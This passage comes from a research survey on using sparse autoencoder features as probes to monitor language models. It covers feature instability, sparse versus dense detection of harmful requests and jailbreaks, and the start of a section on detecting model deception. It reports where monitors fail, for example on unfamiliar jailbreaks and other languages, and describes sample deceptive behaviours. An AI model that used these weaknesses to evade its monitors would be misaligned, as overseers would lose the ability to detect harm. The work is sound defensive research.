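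Retention can also be used to change how a monitor's alarms are explained. The usual explanation ranks features by their contribution to the score, $z_j w_j$, where $z_j$ is the feature's strength on the prompt and $w_j$ is its weight. Fomin multiplies this by retention, $r_j$, and ranks by $z_j w_j r_j$, which moves shortcuts down the list. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for their replacements. This difference follows almost automatically from including retention in the ranking. Fomin leaves testing whether people find the new lists more useful to future work.

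I think a more basic problem is that the weighted list hides the cause when a shortcut sets off the alarm, because the probe still computes its score from $z_j w_j$. In one of Fomin's examples, the probe correctly flagged a jailbreak written in plain English, but a feature labelled as non-English text or encoding made the third-largest contribution (10.8), behind "toxic roleplay" (15.9) and "harmful AI responses" (13.4). A reviewer should be able to see that contribution. The weighted list is better suited to deciding which features to investigate before deployment, and the unweighted list to explaining what the monitor did.

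### The same lasso on two halves of the data

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) measured selection more directly in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, using brain scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences. For each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, they looked for SAE features of the sentences that predicted its response. They kept the 8,000 most promising features out of about 32,000, used a lasso to choose an average of 18 per voxel, and refitted the chosen features with a squared penalty. An operator could build a sparse probe in the same way, except that the label here is continuous.

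To test stability, they split the sentences into two separate sets and repeated the selection on each. The top 15 features across all the voxels they analysed had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, meaning that 11 of the 15 appeared in both lists. The overlap for single voxels was much lower, averaging 0.24 for voxels that respond to abstract content and 0.19 for those that respond to concrete content. Two lists of ten features with these overlaps would share only about four and three features, respectively.

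The lower figures are the better guide for a monitor, which is a single regression. Pooling results over hundreds of voxels averages out much of the chance variation, which an operator with one label and one training set can't do. But 100 sentences per half is a very small dataset and brain recordings are noisy, so a probe trained on thousands of labelled prompts should do better, at least for features that are active often. Both halves also used the same SAE, so the overlap reflects only the change of sentences.

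### The same data with a new seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, and changing only these weights can change most of the features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random seeds.

The researchers paired the features of two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what the feature adds to the SAE's copy of the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

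By this rule, two SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Suppose a monitor's documentation names ten features, and the operator retrains the SAE with a new seed. If the ten were drawn at random from the Llama dictionary, on average three would have a counterpart in the new SAE, and the audit would have to start again for the other seven. The chance that all ten would have counterparts is about 6 in a million.

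A feature with a clear description may still not reappear when the SAE is retrained. In one of the Pythia SAEs, a feature detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in several SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one were also easy to describe.

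Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training. The least frequently active features were also the least likely to reappear. This is a particular problem for rare harms, because there are already few labelled examples for estimating their features' weights.

Public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can make features seem more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Finding a feature in two of those SAEs therefore doesn't show that it would reappear in one trained from a different seed.

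### Lost features, or a different choice of directions?

An average over the whole dictionary may understate how often a monitor's features reappear, because they aren't chosen at random. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated each feature's chance of reappearing. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, a small, old model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

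The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Features reappeared much more often than they did for Llama, probably in part because the dictionary was an eighth of the size and the matching rule ignored encoder directions. Requiring one-to-one pairs made almost no difference.

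If ten features were drawn at random from this dictionary, seven or eight would reappear in a new run on average, and all ten would reappear about 6% of the time. If the operator chose only from the stable features, all ten would reappear at least about 60% of the time. Estimating these rates takes many training runs, which is feasible for GPT-2 but requires a lot of compute for a large model.

The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them did much less damage to the SAE's copies and to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, so a feature for a broad concept such as break-ins is more likely to reappear than one for a fragment of a word. But a monitor could still need a feature that has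 little effect on average text, because a feature for a rare harm would fit that description.

Gerasimov and colleagues then calculated the main axes of all the unstable feature directions from one run. These axes described the unstable directions from other runs almost as well as those from the first. So although the individual features changed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space.

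An artificial example shows how retraining an SAE can change its features. Each activation had 32 numbers and was built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because an SAE can choose directions within a plane in many almost equally good ways.

The information a monitor needs may therefore still be present even when a named feature isn't. The new SAE may split what the old "break-ins" feature detected among two or three features, each of which also responds to something else. A probe limited to ten features then has to use more of them for the same concept. A dense probe is unaffected. Knowing that a lost feature lies somewhere in the shared region is little help in finding its replacement, because the region's effective dimension was about 60%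 of GPT-2's 768, or more than 450 directions.

### Does more training data help?

More training data makes the features more reproducible, but detection can look fine with far less data than reproducible features require. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose.

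| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE | Shared features, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

A BatchTopK SAE fixes the average number of active features per token, while a ReLU SAE controls it with a penalty on feature strengths. Probes that read a single feature were about as accurate with an SAE trained on 5 million tokens as with one trained on 500 million. But almost none of the BatchTopK features from the 5-million-token SAE closely matched those from the 500-million-token SAE. An operator who checked only accuracy would miss this difference and conclude that the SAE trained on less data was a good substitute.

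The table may even overstate reproducibility. In two of the three example pairs of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Features from runs with independent seeds would probably match less well.

More training data does not remove instability altogether either. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

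### Training more reproducible dictionaries

The type of SAE also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer. The table lists those with about 60 active features per token and the share of the activations' variance that their reconstructions capture.

| Type of SAE | Variance captured | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
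| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU (used in Gemma Scope) | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of features per token, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several of these numbers. In this comparison, the more stable dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately. Like this comparison, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found the opposite in 2025, possibly because the SAEs differed in how many of their features never activate.

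Pooling dictionaries may avoid the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It captured almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and its features were mostly stable. The method is much like stability selection, applied to the dictionary instead of the probe.

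Another proposal, the archetypal SAE, restricts each direction to a mixture of typical activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced its reported stability to starting every run from the same dictionary. They measured the average cosine distance between matched directions from two runs on Pythia-160M, where lower is more stable. With a shared starting dictionary, archetypal SAEs scored 0.170 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.112. Ordinary SAEs with random starts scored 0.200. When archetypal SAEs started from different random dictionaries, they became similar to each other more slowly than ordinary ones did.

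This suggests that an operator could preserve a monitor's documentation with little extra work by initializing the new SAE from the old dictionary, since more of the named features should then carry over. That wouldn't be evidence that these features are the model's true concepts, because the two training runs wouldn't be independent.

In a second paper, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the training itself. Ordinary training leaves a feature's encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_j$ free to drift away from its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. Their method takes an unrestricted vector $\mathbf{a}_j$ and adds just enough of the decoder direction to make the product $\mathbf{e}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$ exactly 1:

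$$\mathbf{e}_j = \mathbf{a}_j + \frac{1-\mathbf{a}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

In small ReLU dictionaries, this cut the share of features that never activate from about 20% to almost zero. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained from different seeds also agreed more throughout training, although the paper plots this gain without giving a number. The product is also useful without the new method. In an ordinary SAE for Pythia, it had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a feature matched one in a second, larger SAE. An operator could calculate it for ten features in seconds and treat values near zero as a warning.

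*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes consistent sparse dictionary learning, the remedy with the most detailed measurements. The method replaces the encoder with a small lasso problem solved for each activation, as in the sparse coding experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, then refits the strengths of the selected features without the lasso penalty. It also discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions. On two vision and two language models, the feature directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the feature strengths had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best SAE on each measure.

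The gain in strengths matters more here, because a probe takes the strengths as its input. Detection did not improve, however. On 113 text-classification tasks with Pythia-160M, five-feature probes using the method had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for those using the best SAEs. The method also solves an optimisation problem for every activation, which offsets some of the compute a probe saves at runtime, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

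### Comparing ten features across two dictionaries

None of these studies applies stability selection to a safety monitor. Fomin tracked the weights of a probe that never drops a feature, Lepori and colleagues studied brains, and the work on seeds compares whole dictionaries, not the few features a monitor would select from them. An operator who wants to know how a particular monitor would fare has to measure it, and that requires matching the features before comparing the selections:

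1. For each named feature, find the feature in the new dictionary with the most similar decoder direction, and check that the encoder directions lead to the same partner.
2. Reject pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.7.
3. Run both SAEs on the same prompts, pool the strengths as the monitor does, and check that the two features are active on the same prompts.
4. Give each accepted pair a common number, and count every other feature as new.
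5. Select features from the new dictionary, and calculate the overlap or stability index with the common numbers.

Step 3 is necessary because a similarity of 0.7 is a lenient threshold. Two directions that similar are still about 45 degrees apart, and each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. At lower similarities, matched features can respond to unrelated content. Ghosh and colleagues show a pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 in which one feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

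Suppose seven of the ten named features have a counterpart in the new dictionary, and the new ten-feature probe includes five of them. The two probes then share five of 15 distinct features, an overlap of 0.33. Three of the original features were lost because the new dictionary has no counterpart for them, and two because their counterparts weren't selected. To prevent the first kind of loss, the operator could start training from the old dictionary or pool several runs. To prevent the second, the operator needs more labelled prompts or a more stable selection method.

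If only the labelled prompts are new, the operator can avoid the first problem by keeping the old SAE. This may not work after an update to the language model, because the activations also change and the old SAE may no longer describe them well. The documentation should therefore identify the exact SAE and model version along with the ten labels.

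## Do sparse probes detect harmful requests as well as dense probes?

Sparse probes usually detect harmful requests less well than dense probes. A probe that reads 5 to 50 SAE features comes close to a dense probe on requests like those in its training set, but tends to fall behind on unfamiliar ones. SAE probes do better in some studies, but in most of these the SAE probe uses often hundreds or thousands of features, drawn from every token, while the dense probe reads a single token.

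### New jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues compared sparse and dense probes most directly. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. A request counts as harmful even if a jailbreak gets the model to answer it, so predicting whether the model will refuse is not enough.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to the harmful prompts, including role-play scripts. They also made some harmful prompts harmless by changing the task, such as asking the model only to count the words in the text. These versions keep all the alarming words, so a probe that relies on vocabulary will misclassify them. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. It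 also had two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on its training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. A probe using the best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. With five or more features, sparse probes closed most of the gap, and with about 20 they were almost perfect on new prompts from the training sources. They did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set.

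Ranking features by class means gave much the same results as selecting them with a lasso and refitting, so a more sophisticated selection method might not help much. But improving the SAEs by training them further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. These probes don't drop any features, so any loss in performance comes from the reconstruction. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts. On the unfamiliar set, it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained further on chats. The original SAE's drop, from 0.999 to 0.951, means that a harmless prompt outscores a harmful one in about 5% of pairs instead of 0.1%. An operator who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

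The dense probe was nearly perfect in this experiment, so no sparse probe could have beaten it by much. Sparse probes have a better chance of showing an advantage on tasks where dense probes make more mistakes.

### Do SAE probes add to an operator's other options?

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such tasks among 113 datasets, using probes with 16 or 128 features. If researchers train many SAE probes and report the best test score, they make SAE probes look better than they are. The team therefore imitated an operator who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

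1. Train five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the activations' main axes of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
2. Choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on the test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the candidates and repeat the choice.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

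The difference can be negative. Suppose the best ordinary classifier scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The operator would choose the SAE probe for its higher validation score and lose 0.02 on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was no surprise. As Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels explain in their own summary of the work, they expected an SAE's loss of information to matter most when a dense probe has all the data it needs. They hoped that a short list of meaningful features would make up for the loss in harder conditions, and tried four:

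- **Few examples.** The training sets had between 2 and 1,024 examples.
- **Unequal classes.** One class made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted inputs.** For eight datasets, the test examples differed from the training ones. Some were in another language, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

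The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets in some of these conditions, but they did not improve average performance in any condition. When labels are wrong or inputs are shifted, the validation data are a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on shifted inputs.

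Choosing among several SAE probes raises the risk of picking a bad one by chance, which could have biased the comparison against them. But when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best ordinary classifier, the SAE probe still did worse on average.

Using more features helped a good deal, with scores rising on almost every dataset as the number increased from 1 to 512. SAEs with more active features per token also made better probes, but dictionary size hardly mattered. Longer feature lists and SAEs with more active features are harder for people to check, which is a problem for a monitor meant to be readable.

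The study is broad, but its evidence about safety is indirect. Only three of the 113 datasets cover toxic or hateful language, and most of the others cover subjects such as sport, geography or news. An average over all of them could hide an advantage in detecting a particular kind of harm.

Using fewer inputs clearly helped on at least one task, predicting whether a language model needs an external tool to answer a question. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), a sparse probe with 151 inputs had an AUROC of 0.934 on new prompts, compared with 0.880 for a dense probe trained on the same 900 prompts. The dense probe had 94,720 inputs, about 105 for each training prompt, and its training score of 0.9998 suggests that it had memorised noise. The sparse probe's inputs were the model's own neurons, not SAE features, so the result is stronger evidence for using few inputs when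 training data is scarce than for using SAEs.

### Results that favour SAE features

Monitoring with SAE features gained support in October 2024, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. On a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, they found that classifiers on SAE features did slightly better than classifiers on raw activations. They used max pooling, which they stressed was important. Kantamneni and colleagues could not repeat the test on the same data because they had no access to it.

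Tillman and Mossing repeated the method at OpenAI and obtained the main favourable result since. Their max-pooled SAE probes beat dense probes that read the last token. They built detectors for harassment and violence from ChatGPT-4o's activations, using 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for several kinds of restricted content. They trained their SAE on general text and chats, without examples chosen for these tasks.

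Performance changed little with the number of features. The competitive 10-feature probe for harassment is the best evidence that a handful can sometimes be enough, but the test set had only 149 passages with harassment. With that few, an AUROC of 0.9 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so a modest difference between 10 features and 1,000 could go undetected.

The advantage did not always carry over to other kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on one format, such as single messages, and tested them on another, such as conversations. In two of four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than last-token dense probes that did equally well on the kind of text they were trained on. Changing the language reduced the SAE probes' performance more than changing the format.

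The study also tested a stronger competitor, a "prompted probe." The researchers followed each passage with a question asking whether it contained the target content, then trained a dense probe on the activation at the end of the question. This probe needed fewer labels than an SAE probe and transferred at least as well as a plain dense probe in all four cases. Its drawback is that the language model has to do extra computation. Combining the two methods helped little more.

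In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a probe using all of an SAE's features detected toxic text better than a dense probe, but probes using only a few features did worse. They added up each feature's strength over all tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise, and then trained a logistic regression on every feature. In tests in several languages with two versions of Gemma 2 9B, this full-feature probe had an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a dense probe on the last token and 0.75 to 0.80 for probes limited to the top 10 to 50 features.

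In another of their comparisons, which averaged over layers and over pairs of training and test languages, the top 10 to 50 features had a higher average F1 than the full set, and their scores varied less. The full set reached the highest individual scores but did very badly on some language pairs. An operator who cares most about avoiding such failures might therefore prefer a short list of features, even if it is less accurate on familiar text.

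*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, tests the simplest detector, which has no weights. The detector flags a text if any of 1 to 10 chosen features is active on any token. The researchers chose features that were active on many more toxic texts than clean ones. On 500 toxic and 500 clean English texts, F1 exceeded 0.90 on both models they tried, and features beyond the first few added little. When they chose the features using a tenth of the labelled examples, the detector kept about 99% of its performance.

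That experiment didn't include a dense probe, so it doesn't show which kind is better. An F1 of 0.90 can also be too low for a monitor. On a balanced test set, it could mean a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be correct.

### What pooling explains

In most of these favourable comparisons, the SAE probe used the whole text, while the dense probe used only its end. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate across the text, as Bricken and colleagues did, gives the dense probe input from the whole text too, but tends to destroy the information it needs.

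Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and a harmful concept is present when the first is larger than the second. A harmful prompt has two tokens with activations (4, 1) and (1, 4), and a harmless prompt has two with (4, 4) and (1, 1). Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens turns both prompts into (4, 4), so no classifier can then tell them apart. An SAE feature that subtracts the second coordinate from the first at each token, and sets negative results to 0, has strengths of 3 and 0 on the harmful prompt and 0 and 0 on the harmless one, so its maximum separates the two prompts.

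A dense probe can instead learn which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues built one with two sets of weights, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. For tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_T$, its score is

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_u}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{v}$ measure how harmful each token looks, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much each token counts. This is called attention pooling, after the mechanism language models use to combine tokens. In the example, setting both to (1, −1) gives the token (4, 1) over 99% of the weight, and the harmful prompt scores 2.99 while the harmless one scores 0. The method also suits monitoring during a conversation, because the monitor only has to update two running totals, the numerator and the denominator.

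The choice of dense probe made a large difference on 60 of the datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary classifiers 2.2% of the time. Max pooling with 128 features raised this win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% after the researchers added attention pooling to the dense probes and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both probe types.

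Tillman and Mossing did not test attention pooling, and Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE features only with last-token dense probes. A dense probe with learned pooling might have matched the SAE probes in both studies.

The benefit of summing features and then binarizing them (setting each to 0 or 1) is harder to explain away. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarizing made their max-pooled probes worse, but they used 128 features rather than the whole dictionary, and mostly different tasks.

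Pooling also helps explain why two studies of harmful content got different results. Smith and colleagues suspect that they gained little from max pooling because the information about harmful intent is already concentrated in one place by the end of the user's turn. Some of OpenAI's passages are long conversations, and a single insult early in one may barely affect the last activation. How much an SAE probe gains from pooling would then depend on where the evidence of harm is.

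The comparison also depends on how clean the data is. Smith and colleagues inspected SAE features to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless sources, then removed those differences. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured the dense probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting and transferred less well. The comparison is still realistic, because an operator can clean the data in the same way and deploy a dense probe, but the score of 0.999 should not be taken as typical.

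Dense probes do much worse in less favourable conditions. When Fomin tested on whole datasets left out of training, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.912. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports 0.806 for a dense probe trained on 2,000 examples, and 0.741 for a similar probe that used the difference between class means instead of learned weights.

### A score below chance

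The largest gaps in favour of dense probes come from SAEGuardBench, which compares eight ways of detecting jailbreaks on six datasets. In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman (2026) reports that dense probes had a higher AUROC than SAE probes on all four models. The gap was 0.237 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.213 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.051 on Llama 3.3 70B. It was about 0.39 on Llama 3.1 8B, because the SAE probe's AUROC was only 0.477.

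Rahman attributes the gaps to SAE training, which minimises squared error and so favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Activations may vary little along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, so the SAE can drop those directions with almost no increase in error. This is consistent with Smith and colleagues' finding that probes performed worse when trained on an SAE's reconstructions of activations.

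Information lost by the SAE does not explain a score of 0.477. If the SAE had lost all the relevant information, the probe would be guessing, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. A score clearly below 0.5 requires a pattern that tends to rank harmless prompts above harmful ones. For example, the probe may have learned a shortcut that is associated with harmful prompts in the training datasets but with harmless ones in the test datasets. The SAE might also have received activations from the wrong layer or model version, or the test set might have been so small that guessing produced 0.477 by chance. Whatever the cause, this probe had almost no ability to rank the test prompts, since reversing its output would raise the score only to 0.523.

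Other researchers have found plenty of information about harm in the same model's SAE features. Fomin's probe on 131,072 features had an AUROC of 0.838 on unfamiliar datasets. It read layer 27, while Fomin's dense probe read layer 31, so the layer may explain part of the difference in their performance. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a classifier on the SAE features of layer 24. On a test set of 300 prompts, half of them harmful, it classified at least 241 correctly.

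Even a method that uses no labels does well on the closely related Llama 3 8B. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.858 to 0.936 with SAE features from that model. The scores stayed within this range as the SAE's sparsity penalty varied by a factor of 1,000, so a poor choice of penalty is unlikely to explain a total failure.

The score of 0.477 therefore seems to reflect something about Rahman's SAE, data or code, and should not count as evidence about Llama 3.1 8B in general. The benchmark's public summary does not explain the score. It also does not specify how many features the SAE probes used or how they pooled them, which makes the other three gaps harder to compare with those in other studies.

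### The comparisons side by side

The table gives AUROC unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Task | SAE features read | Dense probe | SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Biological weapons | Max-pooled features | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent, unfamiliar set | 1 | 0.999 | Does not fit the training set |
| | | 5–50 | 0.999 | Distinctly lower, though nearly perfect on familiar prompts |
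| | | All, through the SAE's copy | 0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied datasets | 16 or 128 | Best of five methods | No average gain |
| | 60 of these datasets | 128, max-pooled | Last token or attention pooling | Wins 8.7% of the time |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence | About 1,000, max-pooled | Lower | Higher, but transfers worse in two of four cases |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Toxic text | 10–50 | F1 0.80–0.85 | F1 0.75–0.80 |
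| | | All | F1 0.80–0.85 | F1 0.85–0.90 |
| Rahman | Jailbreaks, Gemma 2 2B | Not specified | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| | Jailbreaks, Gemma 3 4B | Not specified | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| | Jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Not specified | 0.867 | 0.477 (doubtful) |
| | Jailbreaks, Llama 3.3 70B | Not specified | 1.000 | 0.949 |

In the rows with 50 features or fewer, no sparse probe beat a dense one. The 10-feature harassment probe came closest and was competitive on familiar text. The SAE probes that did beat dense probes all used far more features than a person could check, except possibly those by Bricken and colleagues.

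Two probes with similar AUROC scores can catch very different shares of harmful requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares dense detectors on 12 models. Among detectors with an AUROC above 0.96, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate varied by up to 34 percentage points. A sparse probe that nearly matches a dense one in AUROC might therefore catch far fewer harmful requests at a usable threshold, or possibly more.

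A dense probe can outperform a sparse one and still be unreliable. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that dense probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not work well on another.

### Are the SAEs at fault?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research after these and other disappointing results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to one step in the reasoning during an exchange with Neel Nanda, who co-authored both the DeepMind study and the 113-dataset study.

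Marks argued that sparse probing experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE represents concepts clearly or completely. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, with nothing missing, a sparse probe on those concepts might not generalise better than a dense probe. Marks thought the case for better generalisation was weak from the start. If sparse classifiers don't generalise better, the problem is with using interpretability for this task, whatever method supplies the concepts.

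Another participant in the discussion illustrated how this could happen. Suppose the model has its own concept that resembles harmful intent and correlates at 0.98 with the benchmark's labels. A perfect SAE would find the model's concept, so a sparse probe would inherit the mismatch, while a dense probe could adjust its direction to fit what the labelers meant.

Nanda replied that probing was only one reason for the change of priorities. SAEs had also disappointed in other applications, had known faults such as absorption, and had few convincing successes. He still defended the probing result as evidence, arguing that if SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted sparse probes that were slightly worse than dense ones, but he thought a large gap implies that the SAE has not found the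 right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE is poor.

The probes on SAE copies help decide between the two positions. They use everything the SAE preserves, with no limit on the number of features, so Marks's objection to sparse classifiers doesn't apply to them. They still lost 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, which is good evidence that the SAEs were incomplete. The SynthSAEBench results also support this conclusion, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dense probes detected known concepts better than the SAEs' features did.

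Marks's argument about the single-feature probe is stronger. The probe failed to fit the training set, but we would expect that even with a perfect SAE if harmful intent combines several concepts. High probing scores are just as hard to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that when parts of an SAE were set at random and never trained, single features still predicted concepts about as accurately as those of fully trained SAEs. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a label by chance.

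Marks proposed what he considers a fairer test, in which people choose the probe's features based on their understanding of them. In the main comparisons by Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues, an algorithm chose the features from labelled examples, without human judgement about what they meant. Better SAEs should narrow the gap on new jailbreaks if Nanda's diagnosis is right, but Marks's view implies that some of it will remain even with a perfect SAE, unless human judgement about the features can make up the difference.

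## Can sparse probes detect deception and other misbehaviour by the model itself?

The evidence that sparse probes can detect misbehaviour by the model is weaker than the evidence that they can detect harmful requests. In the closest comparison, SAE probes detected lies about as well as dense probes, but both did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The SAE probes could also use every feature in the dictionary, rather than just a handful. Single features have had some striking successes in distinguishing misaligned models from aligned ones, but not in judging individual answers.

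### What counts as deception?

A person can usually label a request as harmful by reading it. Labelling an answer as a lie also requires knowing what the model believed when it answered, and labelling it as strategic deception requires knowing that the model was trying to mislead someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label this way. They treat a model as believing something to the extent that this assumption predicts its behaviour.

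Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be responding to the name, without trying to change what Alice thinks. Other cases look like fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention"), as if writing a scene. When researchers asked Gemini what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

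A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept to this so firmly that the researchers think its belief may really have changed. If so, its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake, and a deception detector should not flag it.

Labelling from a model's written reasoning avoids some of these problems, because a model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt about its intent. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write out its plan, so a probe trained on these labels may learn to detect only deception that a text monitor would already catch.

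Even perfect labels would not guarantee that a few features are enough to detect deception. Detection would be easiest if one feature were active whenever the model lies, either because it helps produce the lie or as a by-product. Smith and colleagues instead expect simpler forms of deception to have separate mechanisms. Any probe needs a common pattern to generalise, and a ten-feature probe also has little room to cover separate mechanisms individually.

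### Near parity, near chance

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared dense and SAE probes at the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 features. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four sets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by open models.

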